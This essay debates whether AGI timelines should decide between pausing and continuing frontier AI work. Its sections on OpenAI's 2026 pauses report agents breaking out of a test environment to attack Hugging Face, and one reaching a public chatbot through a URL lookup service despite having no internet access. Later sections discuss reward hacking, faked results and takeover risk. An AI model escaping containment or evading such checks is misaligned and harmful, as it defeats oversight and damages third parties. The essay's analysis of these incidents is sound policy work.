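Irreversibility supports a more precise argument that doesn't require anyone to be especially afraid of risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be reversed and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value. Suppose a project is equally likely to turn out safe and gain 100 or turn out unsafe and lose 60. Going ahead now is worth 20 on average, which is already a good bet. Waiting a year loses 10, but by then the developer will know whether the project is safe and will go ahead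 only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth half of 100, minus 10, which is 40, or twice as much as going ahead now.

The argument fails if the developer learns nothing during the year. Waiting is then worth 20 minus 10, or 10, and the developer should go ahead. The central objection to using option value to defend a pause is that this might happen, because researchers learn much of what they know about the faults of advanced models by building and testing them. The argument also fails if a rival builds the system in the meantime, since the developer then no longer controls whether anyone takes the irreversible step.

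People who want development to continue can make an option-value argument too. A government can carry on now and stop later if the evidence gets worse, whereas a pause could lose a lead that is hard to win back. The date matters a great deal to this argument because the option to stop later is worthless once AGI has arrived. With the constant yearly chance from the worked example, the chance that AGI arrives during another year of watching is 21% if the median is 3 years away, 7% if it is 10 years away, and 3% if it is 24. Spending 2027 finding out whether AI research is accelerating therefore looks sensible for someone with a 24-year median, but it is a large gamble for someone with a 3-year median.

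### Do strong policies need a date at all?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. Elmore wants an indefinite pause on frontier development until it is safe to proceed, and argues that this demand doesn't depend on how capable the latest model is or how soon the next one will follow. On this view, a policy that has to change with every forecast is probably too fragile.

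Elmore also says that forecasts encourage people to mistakenly treat the median date as a deadline. They give up projects that would reach their full effect in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker and worse. In the worked example, a 3-year median still leaves a 31% chance that AGI won't have arrived after five years, and a project can do some good before it reaches its full effect.

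Elmore is right about many cases. If the harm from a pause is very small relative to the harm it prevents, all three forecasters in the example should support it, and a new model that moves the median by a year shouldn't change anyone's mind. But the date is irrelevant only to people who already accept that ratio and think a pause would work. With a median of 100 years, the threshold drops below 0.02. Elmore's critics also point out that many of the people with the power to impose a pause are not yet convinced that AGI could come soon. Forecasts based on data have helped get governments to consider the subject, even if campaigners no longer need them.

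Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding will kill everyone. Developers train modern AI systems rather than designing their aims, so a system can end up with aims nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system could achieve such aims, and that people would have no second attempt. They think the timing is very hard to predict but the outcome is not, so they want an international ban now, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive.

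Given their premises, the dates matter less. They think the safeguards are a very long way off, which is close to the bottom row of the table of safeguard times. In that row, even with a 24-year median, there is a 76% chance that AGI comes first. A ban that lasts until the science is ready also can't expire too early.

The disagreement is about the premises. For someone who accepts the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, and who thinks safeguards need five years, the date can change the decision, as it can in part of the example. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that the date doesn't affect whether to have a ban, but it still affects how a ban would work, so anyone drafting one would need to know roughly how long they have. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate is of little use against a system that arrives in two, and a ban that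 must hold for forty years has to keep working despite cheaper chips, better algorithms and many changes of government.

### Acting on forecasts and acting on events

Most policies set a condition, or trigger, for changing course, rather than continuing or banning research unconditionally. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A trigger can also be based on a forecast, so that the policy changes before the predicted event happens. In 2026, two companies provided an example of each approach, though both examples were more complicated than they first appeared.

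Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It contains a threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It will "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

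Doubling here means getting two years' progress in one. Since the gains multiply, a company whose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year would need it to grow 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. These statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

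The word "expect" is needed because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened to it.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. If so, the company's determination came almost four months late, and at double speed, four months bring eight months' worth of progress. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who read METR's later report in November, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

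The disadvantage of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. A company that can use private forecasts to declare a threshold met can also decline to declare it when its forecasts support doing so, and outsiders wouldn't know.

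Anthropic also did not commit to stopping when it met the threshold. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports for outside review. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged in an earlier version of the policy to stop training above a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead.

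OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began when thousands of OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company announced the slowdown and new security measures on 18 August, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

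OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites, as well as the incident, preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. So OpenAI was responding partly to an estimate of what a new model could do.

Events have a clear advantage as triggers. Nobody at OpenAI could dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as the product of doubtful assumptions, and a company can more easily explain a halt to its staff and investors after something has visibly gone wrong. But a company that stops because of an incident tends to fix the fault behind that incident and then restart, and the next agent may find a different fault. This drawback appeared within weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was not supposed to have internet access, found a way to send queries to a public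 chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses, and the company paused training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, takes this as a sign that the August improvements were not enough.

An incident also can't trigger a response until somebody notices it. After July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other cases in which its agents had acted on the internet without permission, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. And waiting for an incident assumes that the first serious one will be small enough to recover from, as July's was, but the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be too large.

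These two cases do not show that events are more likely than forecasts to lead to a pause. Anthropic had removed the halt from its policy months before it met the threshold, so it would probably have responded in much the same way if it had relied on observed progress. The choice of trigger should depend on the danger. Incidents are a reasonable guide to failures that are frequent, visible and limited in damage. If the danger could be irreversible, or the response would take years to organise, somebody has to act on a forecast and accept some false alarms.

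Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers for an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and they prefer to use indicators for continuing assessment. Their own suggestion about software projects shows the problem with a trigger, since whether AI has reached it depends on which tasks one picks. Redwood Research estimates that METR's 12-hour horizon from February 2026 becomes 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked software tasks, but only four to six hours on tasks from inside AI companies.

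Still, governments may have ignored the earlier milestones because nobody had committed to acting on them. An indicator that leads only to further assessment is easy to ignore. A possible compromise is to commit in advance to a modest response, such as an outside review or a short waiting period, so that a false alarm does little harm.

### What forecasting skill can't settle

All of these choices require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and good forecasters have no special claim to make that decision. An excellent record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue is a reason to take someone's probabilities seriously, but it is unrelated to how many lives they would risk for an earlier cure for cancer, or whether they would weigh the interests of future people equally with those of people alive now.

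The two kinds of judgement often appear in the same sentence. In an essay that Axios quotes, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Few people know more than Pachocki about how well the monitoring works, but being chief scientist doesn't make him an authority on how well it has to work before a company may expose everyone else to the remaining risk.

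Axios also quotes two Anthropic researchers who seem to see the danger similarly. Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but also said Anthropic was trying its best. They may disagree about some facts, such as whether a more careful company does good by staying in the race. But neither could determine whether to stay at Anthropic from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

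A philosopher might object that facts and values can't be fully separated. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The same issue arises with Anthropic's threshold, which was a speedup in progress by a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the company's private risk report implied a factor of 1.97. The measurements were so uncertain that deciding whether the company had crossed the threshold meant deciding whether a false alarm or a missed one would be worse.

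Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide. Good forecasters already do roughly this, and Jeffrey's argument is a strong reason for Anthropic to publish a probability that it has crossed its threshold, not just a verdict. Reporting probabilities moves the largest value judgement, how much risk to accept, out of the forecast, though forecasters still make others when they choose which milestone to date and when to stop looking for errors in a model.

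In other industries, public bodies usually make that choice. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable when an industry imposes it on a member of the public. Engineers estimate the risk from a particular plant, but they don't set the limit. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit. Other experts can show why if his estimate is far too high, but if it is roughly right, the public has as much standing as any forecaster to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

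## Is a distant AGI a reason to continue?

Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can argue for continuing research in four steps:

1. AGI will probably not arrive for decades.
2. Present AI systems do not pose the dangers that people fear from AGI.
3. Stopping now would give up real benefits.
4. People will design better safeguards once they know what the technology looks like.

Stopping AI research would give up some benefits whenever AGI arrives, and we can check what present systems can do without a forecast. But the claim about safeguards depends on the date, because engineers and legislators need some years between learning what AGI will be like and having to deal with it. If AGI is due around 2050, the next several generations of models, like present ones, will probably lack its dangers, and a long pause starting now would delay them all.

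The claim about safeguards is stronger than it may look. A researcher trying to make AGI safe in 1990 would probably have worked on programs built from hand-written rules, and very little of that work would apply to a modern language model. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made a similar point in 2015 when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Why AI might spread slowly

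The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform society but can be kept under human control without drastic policies. They expect the transformation to take decades, because a better model has little economic effect until someone builds a product with it, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it.

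Some of their best evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex tools can fail in ways that testing misses. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

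Learning from the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but the process took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as was safe.

Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That figure is surely out of date, since AI companies' revenue has grown enormously since then, but the wider economy has changed much less.

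Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They write that it holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may have misunderstood it. AI's results in mathematics therefore don't refute the argument, and the argument isn't evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher is decades away.

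The argument assumes that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear counterexample, since the agents escaped from a test and no customer had to adopt anything first. A more capable system could do much more harm in the same way, even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt AI.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The reply still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because if AI is abnormally powerful, slowing down could weaken a country's defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

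Slow diffusion also weakens the claim that a pause would cause large losses. If businesses need decades to make full use of the models they already have, they would lose little at first by waiting two more years for the next ones. People who expect slow diffusion can still oppose a pause, but they should expect most of the losses to come later.

### Resilience and restriction

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their policy position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market because unemployment is below 5% and employment is rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable, but he thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action.

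Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They oppose restriction because they think it would take great effort and wouldn't last. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. Rivals can match the leading models within months, and so can open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license releases and perhaps restrict what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction how far they would take such controls.

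They prefer resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, people responded with safer browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws rather than limits on access to computers. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders to synthetic biology companies and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

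Resilience is a good answer to attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but a much weaker one to a misaligned system that outperforms people at nearly everything, because the defenders might not get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. Their opposition to drastic measures depends on that view at least as much as on slow diffusion. They warn that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Policymakers also need to know how likely that is, and the 2025 essay describes what they consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities for the others.

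They are also less confident than they once sounded about how much governments are doing. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the answer to how prepared we are for catastrophic risks is "We have work to do but we're on track." In the 2026 essay, the authors call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and say that the federal government has yet to act even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

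In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) later said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a subsequent note, he argues that AI can take over every task someone can specify and still leave people in control, provided they do enough of the work between tasks. Fully closing the loop could end that control. He considers the closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. So a leading defender of the view that AI is a normal technology sees a case, independent of when AGI arrives, for regulating one kind of frontier research.

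### Erdil's 2040 median

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from 27 November (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo, the other guest, thinks the full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which recursive self-improvement produces about ten years of progress in six months without extra computing power or much new real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely within three years. Erdil puts it at 10–20%, because the evidence that self-improvement would go that far is too weak for high confidence.

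Erdil doesn't expect slow progress in the meantime. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and both predictions will be easy to check.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel advertised the episode with a line that gives one possible reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This objection leaves room for a later pause. Patel reports that the two guests agreed on more than expected, including that the world needs a sensible plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

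Erdil's 2040 forecast supports the first step of the argument for continuing, that AGI is probably not imminent. But he also sees up to a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years, which a reader told only "2040" would probably not guess. His forecast therefore gives much weaker support for waiting for a clearer picture before designing safeguards.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

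Some researchers who doubt that AGI is near object to discussing it at all. Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey of AI authors. He told Scientific American in early 2024 that vague talk of extinction is "being used as a smokescreen" to distract from urgent current problems. Critics in the same article named discrimination, privacy and labour rights among these problems.

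In the University College London survey, only 3% of researchers gave existential risk as their main worry, according to Responsible AI UK. Malicious use was the most common, at 11%, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's milder label for AI, "normal", in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and that he is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

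The distraction objection is a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone, because if deepfakes and biased decisions are the urgent problems, the remedy is to regulate them. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms from present AI, such as misinformation, job losses and environmental damage. Most of those laws would limit how people use AI, but rules on energy use or training data would also limit how companies build it.

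It is also unclear whether attention to existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so legislators with limited time might still neglect one problem for the other. Katja Grace, who helped lead the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful.

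### Are a few decades enough time to prepare?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. Russell argues that it is similarly unreasonable to expect AGI in a few decades and do nothing about it.

The analogy is a good argument against complacency, but it is less useful for deciding whether to continue AI research. The aliens will come whatever we do, and we can't study them before they arrive. People could decide not to build AGI, and they can learn about it by building its predecessors.

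Thirty years may also be too little time to prepare for AGI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs fell. If a treaty on AGI took as long, starting now, it would take effect around 2051, just after the 2050 date that the LEAP experts gave for AGI if it arrives this century. The technical work may be no faster, since nobody knows how long it will take to make a system reliably safe when it is much more capable than people.

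Even sceptics now expect AGI sooner than they did. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had become short. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI within a decade or two, which used to be a bold prediction. Erdil, for example, expected AGI to take another three decades when Patel interviewed him in 2025. His median for full automation, which is if anything a harder milestone, is now 2040, about 14 years away.

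Ng's point about Mars has weakened too, because it is now clearer what form the technology is taking. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago many in his field said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. He points out that all of this has now happened and complains that doubters keep choosing new signs to wait for. We can't infer from these events when AGI will arrive, and a sceptic can fairly say that the agents did little damage. But anyone who planned to design safeguards once the technology was known now has real failures to study.

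AGI may work quite differently from today's systems, as most respondents to the AAAI survey seemed to expect. Some safety work on current models would then be wasted, but trained inspectors and secure laboratories would still be useful.

### Why Patel stopped expecting a longer wait

Patel himself had argued that AGI would take longer than many people in the AI industry expected. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models could learn to use a web browser or Excel. An AI that learned on the job, as people do, would make such training pointless, so Patel took the spending as a sign that nobody was close to building one.

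Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his view of whether AI needs to learn like a person before it can speed up AI research. He had not concluded that AI could already learn that way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job.

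Mathematics was the main reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can measure. If AI gets very good at this narrow kind of work, it could produce the general learner that is missing now.

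Patel also cites figures from inside the companies. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over one summer, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000.

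Narayanan wrote his note about the closed loop in response to the same Anthropic figures, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In many software companies AI now writes almost all the code, yet products ship only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects much the same in research. The figures on Claude's share of the work and on spending can't resolve this question because they measure how much work people give to AI, not the results. METR's estimate is better evidence for Patel's view because it measures how fast the models improve, though only on well-specified tasks.

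Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is finding a measure of progress that models can't game and the data to improve on it. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped pay for a study of how the early, text-prediction stage of training improved between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more. AI researchers do this work, so it could be automated along with the rest of their job.

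Mowshowitz is less impressed by such changes of mind, because he thinks much of the evidence had been public for months and people were correcting their own earlier failure to take it seriously. Erdil could see nearly all the same evidence and still forecast 2040 two weeks after Patel's essay, so the evidence doesn't compel anyone to give up a long timeline. But Patel revised his view in about three months, far less time than a government needs to train its first inspectors, so even policymakers who share the sceptics' view today can't count on a long warning.

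### Continuing while preparing

People who expect a long wait can reasonably reply to Russell that preparing does not require stopping. Governments can hire technical staff and open negotiations while companies train new models, and safety researchers learn a great deal from testing those models. For someone whose median forecast for AGI is 2050, who sees only a small chance of it arriving much earlier, and who considers the danger moderate, preparing while research continues is usually better than a pause. A short pause now would probably end long before AGI arrived, and one that lasted until then would give up decades of useful products.

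The reply fails if nobody prepares. A government can't consistently reject limits on AI companies because resilience is better and then refuse to fund resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accuse the American government of doing roughly this. Mowshowitz proposes that both sides' plans meet two conditions. They shouldn't assume that superintelligence can't come in 2027, and they should include a fallback in case it takes longer. Continuing as now fails the first condition. Continuing most research while building up testing and security, and restricting the closed loop that worries Narayanan, has a better chance of meeting both.

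A long timeline can justify all of that, but not indifference, which would require believing that AGI will never arrive or that it will be safe without anyone working to make it so.

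## Is a near AGI a reason to stop or slow down?

To someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, preparing while companies carry on building looks much less safe, because most of the preparation would come too late. The usual argument for slowing down has four steps:

1. AI may soon automate AI research.
2. AI may then improve faster than people can learn to control it.
3. Companies are not on track to align systems that capable.
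4. People therefore need more time than the present pace will give them.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive supports the first step of the argument and part of the second. Someone can accept a 2027 date and still reject the conclusion because they think alignment is going well or that people would waste the extra time.

### Can AI take over AI research?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is the best-known evidence, but it doesn't show which parts of a researcher's job AI can do. Anthropic gives figures for particular kinds of work in *When AI builds itself*. Whenever the company releases a model, staff give it code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs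 four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

People set the goal in that test, and choosing goals is what AI still does worst. To measure this kind of judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because every case was one where the researcher had gone wrong, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's suggestions. But neither flaw obviously explains the improvement over five months.

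Sceptics say that the work humans still do is the part that matters. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may never produce good judgement about which problems matter. It replies that great new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up research without having any great ideas. Anthropic also describes a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because judgement can't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. It thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. But the abilities in dispute are the hardest to measure, which weakens this evidence.

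Some researchers were wary of Anthropic's warning when it appeared in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier. METR's assessment in November partly addresses this suspicion, though METR had to rely on data from Anthropic.

### Would control keep up?

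Cotra writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against that compounding.

Forecasters disagree about which effect will be stronger. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion within three years at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10–20%, but Patel reports that neither sees this as a huge difference.

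Rapid progress would matter less if people could reliably check each system before depending on it. Christiano doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong, and the attack on Hugging Face in July supports his doubt. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. A company that takes days to notice its agents breaking into another firm would struggle to supervise AI that does a year's research in a month.

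One counter-argument, raised in Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that misalignment would itself slow self-improvement. A company gains little from an automated researcher that fakes its results, so it would have to fix that fault before going much further. This argument applies only to faults that spoil the research, since a system that did excellent research while pursuing some other aim wouldn't slow self-improvement.

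### Is alignment on track?

Some people working on AI safety are not confident that the work is on track. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is slightly more hopeful. In Reed's summary of a podcast interview from June, Irving says that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work once AI goes from human-level to superhuman. He expects superintelligence within two to three years.

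Christiano expects existing methods to help for the next few generations of models. Developers can fix reward hacks, where a model scores well by cheating instead of doing the task, and build better graders. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion.

In a small trial of this idea, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People overseeing a superintelligence would be in the weak model's position. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing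 power.

The result is impressive, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which they could do because they knew the correct answers. Nobody will have correct answers with which to score a system that is better than people at everything.

Amodei is the most prominent optimist among those who want to slow down. He believes developers can build AI safely and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small", and he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A better argument for optimism is that current models mostly behave well. Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much one can infer from this about later systems, which might outnumber and outthink people.

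Nobody can yet demonstrate that alignment will succeed, though none of this shows that it will fail. Whether that uncertainty is enough to justify a pause depends on how bad failure would be.

### What the different camps ask for

Company employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Between then and the end of November, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, attacked the pursuit of self-improving AI altogether in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In November, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or pace it substantially, and Christiano asked for a narrower pause. Amodei set out his proposals for legislation at the end of that month.

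| Who | What they want now | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement | High confidence that developers can build such systems safely |
| Christiano | A stop to improving the algorithms that train AI | Security good enough to prevent theft |
| Amodei | Compulsory risk assessment and outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Each wait ends on schedule unless an agency extends it |
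| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | They have not asked for a slowdown yet |
| Leaders of the Future of Life Institute | An immediate end to Anthropic's drive for self-improving AI, and laws that bind its competitors too | No end date |

When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development in September, Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel also argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely.

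Christiano has the most specific answer, which is to improve security. Suppose a company discovers much better training methods, then slows down because its models are misbehaving. If a rival has stolen the methods, it can race ahead, and slowing down no longer makes anyone safer. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop discovering such methods until they can protect them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thinks improving security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

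This argument also appeals to people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead, even if they don't worry about misalignment at all. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, and he admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

Amodei would use the time for alignment research. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading laboratories did. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes current models are far more informative,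 so he expects a lot from an extra year or two.

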